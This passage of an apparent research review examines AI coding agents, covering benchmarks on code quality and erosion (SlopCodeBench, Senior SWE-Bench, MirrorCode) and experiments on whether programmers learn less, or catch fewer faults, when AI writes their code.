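The repairs in this study were small, averaging about 17 changed lines in the human versions. A reviewer has far more to object to in a change of 500 lines, so the gap could be wider for bigger tasks. The models also had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor normally reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. Some of the rules favoured the models, because METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers not to expect new tests. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than a year old by late 2026. The study is good evidence that tests overstate how much finished work a model produces, but weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

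### When agents extend their own code

A SWE-bench task ends when the patch passes the tests. In a real project, other developers have to build on that patch, and a bad design decision may not cause trouble until months later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by having agents repeatedly extend their own code. Its 36 problems are divided into a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from a description. At each later one, it gets new requirements and its code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of the earlier conversation. The descriptions specify what the program must do but leave its internal design to the agent, which never sees the tests.

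In one problem, the agent has to build a tool for searching code. The tool first has to search only Python files, then JavaScript and C++ as well. Later checkpoints add searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that spreads Python-specific logic throughout the program at the start has to rework it when the next languages are added.

Under the main score, called strict, a checkpoint counts only if the program passes all of its tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints, so an uncorrected mistake at one checkpoint also fails every later one. Orlanski and colleagues also report an isolated score, which ignores the earlier checkpoints' tests, and a core score, which covers only behaviour that the description states or shows. Of the 15 models tested, GPT-5.5 did best, with 14.8% on the strict score, 28.1% on the isolated score and 66.8% on the core score.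 No model passed every checkpoint of any problem.

The more unusual part of the study measures how the code itself changes. One measure, erosion, tracks how much of a program's complexity has piled up in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a function, which goes up by one with each "if" or loop. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

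**mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)**

**erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions**

**verbosity = lines that are wasteful or duplicated ÷ all lines**

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and four functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have a mass of 5 × 5 = 25 each, or 100 together. Erosion is 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67, close to the average of 0.68 for the agents' code.

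Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a person would probably have written one shared helper.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects and 13,667 changes from their histories. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44. Hobby projects and famous ones had similar averages. Some erosion is normal, since it rose in 53% of the human projects, but the agents' code eroded about five times as fast per step.

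That last figure probably exaggerates the difference, because a checkpoint adds a batch of new features, while a single change in a project's history may alter only a few lines. The verbosity measure is also somewhat biased against agents, because the researchers based its 137 rules for wasteful code partly on examples of agents' code. Under the basic instructions, the agents had only to produce a working solution.

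Better instructions made the code cleaner from the start, but in most cases its quality still declined from one checkpoint to the next. The researchers tried one prompt that listed bad habits to avoid and another that required a written plan first. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, which is lower than the human average. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4's code improved over time, an exception to the general decline. The two prompts raised costs by 12.1% on average.

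It's less clear that erosion makes agents fail. The core score fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled, which would fit with messy code getting harder to extend. But later requirements may simply be more difficult. The results with different prompts also count against this explanation. With the list of bad habits in its prompt, GPT-5.5 wrote much cleaner code, but its strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Erosion may do most of its harm over hundreds of changes, and these problems have only three to eight checkpoints. It may also be a bigger problem for human readers than for agents.

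Newer models have made only modest progress on the strict score. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the public leaderboard of a data company that helps fund the benchmark, gave these results in November 2026:

| Model | Strict score | Isolated score | Core score | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
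| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium effort) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra-high effort) | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Human projects (average) | – | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by three checkpoints out of 196 on the strict score. Astra's code is less repetitive than the average human project, but it has a larger share of its complexity in large functions than GPT-5.5's code does. At extra-high effort, Opus 5.5's erosion fell to 0.50, and its strict score was slightly lower.

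A strict score of 16% understates how well models do, because a program that handles 99 cases out of 100 still fails the checkpoint. Models usually get the stated requirements right, with core scores around 70%. The researchers also discarded problems that leading agents could solve in one go, and they didn't measure how many checkpoints a human programmer would pass.

The programs are also small. They include a backup scheduler, a password manager and a route planner for an online game, and the agents typically spent between 5 and 15 minutes on each checkpoint. Programs like these should fit easily in a modern context window, so the difficulty of searching a large codebase can't explain the failures. Agents working on a million lines would face that difficulty too.

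### Behaviour and quality in large projects

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* is closer to ordinary work on a large system. Its 100 tasks come from real pull requests to 12 open-source projects, which range from 148,000 to 3.8 million lines of code. Most of the developers who wrote them had made at least 100 changes to the project. About half of the public tasks are new features, and most of the rest are bugs the agent has to investigate.

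The instructions resemble a message from a colleague. In one, the agent must find out why a backlog of database records keeps growing on live systems until someone restarts them, although customers notice nothing wrong. That message is 549 characters long and refers to almost no specific code. A SWE-Bench Pro example on the same page has 5,888 characters and specifies the functions to write, including their names and behaviour in unusual cases. Such detailed instructions spare the agent much of the work of understanding the system.

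Short instructions allow many valid solutions, so a fixed set of tests would reject some of them. For new features, a second agent writes tests to suit each solution, following an expert's plan. A solution counts towards the basic score if it passes all behavioural checks. To count towards the "tasteful" score, it must also avoid unnecessary code, follow the project's conventions and compare reasonably well with the expert's own version. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, make many of these judgements.

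*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shared first place on the tasteful score in July 2026, with 34.7%. Each solved 33 of the 95 tasks that counted. Together they solved 55 different tasks, but only 13 of those were solved by all three. That suggests a company could gain a lot by trying several models, if someone can tell which solution is good. Opus 5 had the best basic score, at 62.1%.

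Later results on the Snorkel AI leaderboard, from November 2026, show quality improving while correctness stays level:

| Model | Basic score (behaviour) | Tasteful score (behaviour and quality) | Share of working solutions that also passed on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
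| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

The best models still write code that doesn't behave correctly in almost two out of five tasks, and more than a third of their working solutions fall short on quality. The second figure is similar to METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of patches that pass tests, although here the tasks are larger, the models newer and the judges mostly AI. The judges agreed reasonably well with human reviewers when Snorkel AI calibrated them, and the passing mark was low, at anything above 2 points out of 5. A judge that compares each patch with one expert's version may still mark down good alternatives. All the models used the same simple harness, so a company with better tools might get better results.

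Two other recent benchmarks show a similar difference. OpenAI's coding results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, included neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-Bench Pro. Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE, which tests only how the code behaves, and 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode, which also grades code quality. The tasks differ too, so the grading of quality doesn't account for the whole gap. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to reuse existing code, follow conventions and avoid unnecessary complexity.

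### Rebuilding a whole program

By contrast, agents do very well on some much larger jobs. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, agents rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case of a rarely used command.

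The benchmark covers 25 programs, including compression tools, interpreters for programming languages and small Unix utilities. At the benchmark's launch in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier would have solved about 30%. No model solved any of the largest programs, but even failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. One run on a large program lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's regular leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows each attempt up to seven days and 10 billion tokens, so its scores aren't comparable with those from June.

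The original programs may have been in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others they had memorized. It concludes that memorization doesn't explain most of the results but may have helped.

These scores are hard to reconcile with SlopCodeBench, where the same Opus 4.7 passed 8.2% of the checkpoints on much smaller programs. Both benchmarks require every test to pass, so strict grading can't explain the difference. Effort may explain part of it, since Opus 4.7 spent about seven minutes and $2 on an average SlopCodeBench checkpoint, a tiny fraction of what it spent on gotree. The larger difference is probably in what the agent can find out while it works.

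### Copying a program and maintaining one

In MirrorCode, the original program's behaviour is a complete specification for the new code. The agent can run the original program any number of times, with any input, so it can test how the program handles a strange input and copy the result. Epoch AI also supplies documentation, example tests and a tool that checks the new code against those tests before the agent submits it.

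Maintenance rarely offers anything like this. Suppose the invoicing company asked an agent to rewrite its whole system in a newer programming language. The agent could give the old system an undated invoice, see that it sends no reminder, and make the new system do the same. Fixing the broken export button is a smaller job, but it is harder to tell what the correct behaviour is. The existing system handles reminders correctly but not exports, and nobody has written down which of its behaviours people want to keep, which an agent can't learn by running the old program.

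An agent rebuilding a program also starts with an empty folder, so it can choose its own design and doesn't have to understand why someone wrote an odd piece of code years ago. The programs in MirrorCode run from the command line on one machine, so no other service depends on how quickly they respond. The task ends when the outputs match. Nobody grades how readable the code is or asks for new features later, so a rebuilt program could score 100% and still be very hard to maintain.

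The result is still useful to companies that want to replace old systems, because they have the original to copy. It also suggests a way to make some maintenance safer. Before releasing the date fix, the invoicing company could run the old and new versions on the same real invoices, with emails switched off, and list every difference in output. The list would include the working export and several hundred demands for payment, and a person or model would then have to recognise that only the export was intended. The comparison would miss the duplicate payments unless the test setup included the payments service.

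## Whether programmers learn less when AI writes the code

To use such a list, somebody has to look at several hundred payment demands and realise that the date fix caused them. A developer who has worked on the reminder job would see it quickly. Developers have mostly learned this sort of thing by changing code and finding out what they broke, and agents now do much of that work.

### Why the work itself might teach

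The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this worry long before AI coding tools, in *Ironies of Automation*, a short 1983 paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hard ones. The operator watches a plant that normally runs itself and takes over when something goes wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, but has had less practice than someone who controls the plant by hand every day.

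Bainbridge also noticed that early automated plants benefited from operators who had first learned the job manually. Later generations wouldn't have that experience. She concluded that the most successful systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the most investment in training.

Senior developers in 2026 resemble those early operators because they learned to program by hand and now supervise agents. But a plant operator may have to react within minutes, whereas a reviewer can spend an afternoon on a change, run the code and ask a model questions about it.

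*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on a standard distinction in psychology between performance, which is how well people do a task while practising it, and learning, which is what they keep after a delay and can apply in new conditions. Practice that makes people recall things, check their work and correct mistakes feels hard, but it often produces more lasting learning than practice that goes smoothly. Psychologists call these obstacles "desirable difficulties".

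The junior developer at the invoicing company spent an hour searching before finding the undated drafts. Most of that hour was a waste from the company's point of view. But someone who opens six wrong files along the way may come across the reminder job, and an agent that goes straight to the date function removes that chance. (Plenty of difficulties teach nothing useful. An hour lost to an expired password doesn't make anyone better at invoicing software.)

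Fan also separates two situations that arguments about AI and skill often mix up. People in the "stock" state already have a skill and use AI to apply it. People in the "formation" state are still acquiring the skill. The state depends on the subject as well as the person, so an engineer with 20 years' experience is back in formation when learning an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. Fan defines the result of formation as a change in what someone can do without the tool:

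**ΔK = K₁ − K₀**

K₀ is a person's unaided ability before a period of using AI, and K₁ is their unaided ability afterwards, including on new problems and after a delay. The quality of the work they produce with AI is a separate quantity and can be high even when their unaided ability has not changed (ΔK = K₁ − K₀ = 0).

AI companies have records of millions of conversations that show what people asked for and what they got, but not what those people could do alone a month later. Fan calls this the stock–formation gap and argues that existing data can't establish whether AI is eroding skill across the population. Experiments can measure changes in skill, but they are small and short.

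### The Trio experiment

The most detailed experiment on working programmers is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done at Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week, had tried AI coding tools and had never used Trio. Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a network. Trio has its own concepts, so even a fluent Python programmer starts out knowing almost nothing about it.

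Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants an AI assistant. After a warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Participants got instructions, starter code and a short explanation of the concepts. The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It had access to the participant's code and would write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and concepts.

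The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. Anthropic and Shen and Tamkin all describe this as "17% lower", meaning 17 percentage points, but the relative difference is about a quarter. The gap may be slightly smaller, since Shen and Tamkin also give it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and Anthropic's chart shows the group without AI at about 65%.

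The averages differed by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 77% of the people without AI would have scored above the average of those with it. The p-value was 0.01, so a gap at least this large would turn up in about one in a hundred experiments if AI made no difference.

People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

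The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, but their screen recordings suggest an explanation. People without AI made more errors, including errors specific to Trio, and had to fix them alone, while both groups read plenty of code.

Of the 52 participants, 29 had been programming for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people learning a new library than about beginners, and it gives some reason to think that experienced developers also learn less when they use AI.

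The finding runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company sells a coding assistant, but critics have still objected to the study. The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, points out that half of the people with AI spent most of their time retyping its code by hand. Without them, the AI users were 25% faster. Excluding people because of how they behaved undermines the random comparison, but the retyping is a fair reason not to cite the study as proof that AI saves no time. It doesn't explain the AI users' low quiz scores, because those who retyped the code did as badly as those who pasted it.

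Motivation is a harder problem. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as possible. They knew a quiz would follow but had little other reason to learn Trio. An engineer who expects to maintain Trio code for two years might ask the assistant very different questions.

Keeping the comparison group from using AI was also difficult. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Studies that rely on participants' promises not to use AI may well underestimate its effects.

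### Six ways of using the same assistant

Scores within the AI group varied far more than the averages of the two groups did. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | 4 | Had AI write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 22 min | 35% |
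| Iterative AI debugging | 4 | Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanations | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 22 min | 65% |

People in the three low-scoring patterns averaged 33%, and those in the three high-scoring patterns averaged 69%. So half of the AI users scored about as well as the people who had no AI, and the rest scored about half that.

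These results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose how they used the AI. Those who asked good questions may have been the ones who would have learned Trio quickly anyway, and repeated AI debugging could be a symptom of confusion rather than a cause. The groups are also tiny. The 86% is the average of two people, so a third could have changed it a lot.

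About a third of the AI group never asked the assistant to write any code, so the group's average probably understates how much learning people lose when they delegate everything. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which require less thought about what to ask.

### What other experiments found

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave at most five lines of generic example code at a time, so they had to write or adapt the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

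Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. In the last part, everyone used the restricted chatbot to add three features, such as a reset button. The students who had used the agent did slightly better, but they started from more complete programs. After adjusting for that, Balepur and colleagues found that these students did worse. The adjustment is debatable, since their programs were more complete because they had used the agent.

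The agent also hid differences in skill. Students who knew more about web programming built better pages with the chatbot, while nearly everyone built a good page with the agent. But among students who used the agent, the less knowledgeable ones understood their pages less. A manager who judged junior developers only by the code they submitted could easily miss this gap in understanding.

None of these students had to remember anything overnight. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested recall again after 48 hours. They gave early-stage computer science students at the University of New South Wales 30 minutes for three short exercises in the language C. One group had ChatGPT with GPT-4.5, and the other had Google search with its AI features switched off. The students then answered ten questions from memory about the exercises, their own solutions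 and the concepts involved. Two days later they answered the same questions again. Of the 59 students, 55 counted towards the results:

| Measure | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the exercises | 89% | 69% |
| Average time spent | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Students who accurately recalled a line of their code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
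| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The gap in recall was about the same after two days, so the students with ChatGPT must have taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. This may be partly because the other group spent nearly 50% longer on the exercises.

Some of this loss is less worrying than it looks, because students can hardly be expected to recall lines they never typed, and programmers at work can open the file. *More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, came closer to working conditions by letting people look at their code while they answered questions about it. Its 69 participants included 14 professional developers. Each person did two tasks, such as adding features to a Snake game or writing a program to manage a wish list, one with any AI tools they liked and the other without AI. An AI model then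 generated questions about each person's code, such as where it checks that a number is above a limit.

AI more than doubled the amount of work people completed in up to 75 minutes, from a median of 35 points out of 100 to 84. The median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 87.5%. After adjusting for differences in tasks and experience, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated the drop at about 6 percentage points. This is much smaller than the drop in the closed-book experiments, although the many perfect scores may have hidden part of the difference.

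Students' understanding of their work fell most where AI helped most. Twelve of the 13 master's students worked on tests for existing programs. On the task of writing a set of tests from scratch, those with AI completed an average of 90 points out of 100, compared with 46 for those without it. But they answered 55% of the questions about their tests correctly, compared with 93% for those without AI. Undergraduates, whose assignments left less room for design decisions, averaged 82% correct with AI and 85% without it. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because people have less reason to remember details they didn't have to decide.

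Martin-Lopez and colleagues call the ability to answer such questions "code ownership". Bergh and Vassar use "ownership" for the feeling that the code is one's own, and that feeling fell far more sharply. A developer might feel little attachment to a function and still be able to explain it.

Some experiments have not found that people learn less with AI. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier one in which AI raised beginners' scores on Python exercises without significantly changing how much they retained, either immediately or a week later. Outside programming, Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to AI raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked AI for explanations, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains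 when they no longer had it.

On this evidence, people who let AI write a program usually understand that program less well, at least for a few days. It is much less certain that they become worse programmers. The experiments also used models that are old by the standards of late 2026. A better agent makes fewer mistakes for its user to work through, which would tend to widen the gap in understanding, but it can also explain its code better to users who ask.

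### From one session to a career

The newsletter Engineer's Codex objects that Shen and Tamkin didn't measure skill formation in any meaningful sense, only what people absorbed from a 35-minute tutorial. Anthropic accepts that the study doesn't settle whether scores on an immediate quiz predict long-term skill. The experiments would predict a generation of developers who can't supervise AI only if the loss lasted and developers didn't make up for it in other ways.

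There is little evidence that the learning loss lasts. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which people who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than traditional learners on a surprise test after 45 days. But in 45 days at work, an engineer would probably use a new library again, hit an error and look something up, which a single session followed by a test leaves out.

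Developers might also make up the loss by doing more tasks. Goedecke makes this argument, which comes down to a simple product:

**learning per week = tasks per week × learning per task**

Goedecke imagines a developer who learns 75% as much from each task with AI. That developer breaks even by doing a third more tasks (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). The New South Wales students with ChatGPT worked fast enough to fit in 1.47 times as many exercises as those without it, but recalled 0.77 times as much straight afterwards. Multiplying the two gives 1.14, a small gain. For Trio, the times and scores in Anthropic's chart put the AI group at about 1.09 times the speed and 0.77 times the score of the group without AI, which gives 0.84, a loss.

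These calculations are crude because they assume that people spend the time they save on further tasks, that every task has as much to teach, and that the scores reflect only what people learned during the session. But they show that a lower score per task isn't enough to establish that programmers learn less overall when they use AI. The kind of learning also matters. Goedecke suspects that nothing fully replaces working through a codebase by hand, but expects faster engineers to learn about more parts of the system. That broader knowledge could help a lot in the invoicing case, where the fault connected two distant parts of the program.

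Early losses may also compound. Someone who never learned to debug can't easily tell which of an agent's explanations to doubt, and so learns less from the next task too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes the closest test over months, a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted documents with or without AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either good or poor. AI may have helped some of them learn and allowed others to avoid learning.

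### Years of practice on Codeforces

Yao's own study covers a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. It tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming puzzles and enter contests that determine their rating. Of these users, 2,480 had also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school students. Contestants in both competitions work in person without AI.

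Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Someone who submits a model's solution should succeed on the first attempt more often, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these signs into one score.

Among users who hadn't reached either competition, those with a score one standard deviation higher after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain of about 300 points for all users. The link was nearly twice as strong among users who started after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021, and close to zero among those who started before 2019. Yao found no significant link among users who had reached the competitions.

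Among ICPC contestants who had started since 2021, those whose practice had moved further towards the AI-like pattern were slightly more likely to be on teams that solved more problems. Yao's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that qualifying rounds without AI keep out most of the people who depend on it.

This explanation fits the results, but Yao acknowledges that it rests heavily on assumption. Practice habits didn't change abruptly when ChatGPT came out. The shift was also greatest on fairly hard problems, where AI was weaker at the time, although it should have been greatest on easy ones. Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so the ratings may partly reflect AI use during the contests.

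When Yao looked at changes within individuals, users on the open site whose own practice became more AI-like didn't gain fewer points. This is evidence against a simple account in which AI slows learning, and it is more informative than a comparison between different people because it removes stable differences such as talent. The absence of a link among competition finalists depends on which users are included. Under a looser rule, finalists whose practice looked more AI-like also gained less.

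The longest record available shows a small, uncertain sign of harm among ordinary users. It concerns short, self-contained puzzles, so it is weak evidence about learning a large codebase.

### Which skills still matter

A common reply is that programmers have lost skills before without much harm. Few can write machine code, the instructions a processor runs, because programs called compilers produce it. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They expect remembering exact syntax to matter less than system design, and left questions about writing code out of their quiz.

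Engineer's Codex complains that this choice favoured the people without AI, since producing correct code quickly is what AI users do best. That criticism holds if the aim is to compare how useful people are at work, but it matters less if the aim is to identify who could supervise an agent, because supervision depends on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts.

Goedecke argues that employers pay engineers to deliver working software, so an engineer who avoids AI to learn more is doing the job worse. Goedecke also suggests that engineers may eventually need to spend about 20% of their time studying their codebases, much as doctors take professional courses.

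These arguments are more convincing about memorizing code than about debugging. It hardly matters whether a student can recite a line of C two days later, but agents still make mistakes that somebody has to find.

The comparison with compilers is weak for the same reason. Programmers rarely check a compiler's output, because compilers are very reliable and the rules of the programming language define what the output must do. A request to fix the export button, however, doesn't specify how payment reminders should work. If agents one day handle such requests as reliably as compilers translate code, losing the ability to debug could do little harm. Until then, a shortage of debugging skill would be a problem, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that it would be hardest to notice when agents are nearly good enough.

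### Hints, tutoring modes and explanations

The most obvious remedy is to make the assistant withhold the answer. The strongest evidence for this comes from school mathematics. In a trial that Fan describes, Bastani and colleagues studied about a thousand high-school students. Some used a standard GPT-4 assistant, which raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, but they scored 17% lower than students without AI on a later exam. Others used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of students without AI. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but they didn't clearly help students learn more than they would have without AI.

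*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial with 54 learners in three groups. One group had an ordinary assistant, and another had an assistant that acted as a teacher and refused to give complete solutions. The third used AI Cosmos, the system the paper introduces, which followed the same rule but also gave learners a workspace for writing, running and debugging code. Learners then worked alone on a new problem that tested the same concept in a different setting. The AI Cosmos group improved most, both among learners who started with low scores and among those who started with high ones. Each group had only 17 to 19 people, but the result fits the idea that learners benefit from running into errors and fixing them, beyond any benefit from being refused an answer.

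Commercial tools already offer something similar. Anthropic cites Claude Code's Learning and Explanatory modes and ChatGPT's Study Mode as examples, but its account of the Trio study reports no test of them. Their main weakness may be that people have to choose them. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who reported understanding their code less still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. A junior developer with a deadline has even more reason to choose the agent.

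Another idea is to require people to explain AI-written code before they submit it. Bergh and Vassar recommend that universities assess students this way. The evidence for it is mostly indirect and comes from people who chose to ask AI for explanations. Reading an explanation is easier than giving one, so requiring people to give their own might work better than we would expect from those results. But they might also have a model write the explanation.

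Withholding help can also go too far. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback on their work. Students who got only prompts to reflect often didn't act on them. Those who got direct advice were more likely to revise their work, and a mixture of the two led to the most revisions.

Programmers might learn more if they wrote the code and AI commented on it. Fan cites a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them. Their skills improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Conversation is very different from programming, but the arrangement would be easy to copy. The junior developer at the invoicing company would write the date fix, then answer an agent's questions about which other parts of the program use that function and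 what each does with an empty date. The developer would have to check the code to answer them, and would find the reminder job. The company would give up most of the time an agent could have saved on that change.

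## Whether people can find the faults in AI-written code

If an agent writes the date fix instead, the change can work without anyone having looked at the reminder job. Someone then has to discover the connection while checking code they didn't write. In recent experiments, people missed many faults of this kind, often while feeling sure the code was right. It is less clear how much experience helps and how much of the checking machines can take over.

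### What a reviewer does

A reviewer reads the changed lines, traces what they affect, runs the code, and compares its behaviour with the rules the system is supposed to follow. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Most said they read from top to bottom, jumping to other functions when the code called them. Some files showed the prompt that had supposedly produced part of the code, and several reviewers looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to see if they matched.

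Reading the code takes little more than knowledge of the programming language. Anyone who knows it can see that the date function now returns empty text where it used to crash. Tracing is harder because the reviewer also has to check the code that calls the function. A tool can list 40 callers in a second, but the reviewer still has to know which of them might mishandle an empty date. Running the code helps only if the reviewer picks a case that reveals the fault, and exporting an undated invoice doesn't. The last step requires knowing that the company never chases customers for payment on draft invoices, a rule that may not be written down anywhere.

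Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a regression in how people view their mail, which the team noticed only after the merge. Interviewees said that changes like this pass the tests and look right locally, and that seeing what they break elsewhere takes knowledge of the product.

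### How many faults people find

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the invoicing example. The researchers had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a planted fault in the other two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions.

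Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which there were results, or 39%. The researchers traced how each attempt ended:

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault without recognising it | 5 |
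| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the fault another way, such as by inspecting the code | 2 |

Nearly everyone did some checking, and most failures happened because the person never tested anything specific. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example didn't reveal this, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should then be zero.

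In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge whether AI-written assertions were right. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. Each participant saw ten short functions with one assertion each. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, since they approved correct assertions more often than incorrect ones.

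The worst result was for a function that lists the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion kept repeats from the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion fails unless it returns two. Only 10% of those who saw the assertion noticed it was wrong.

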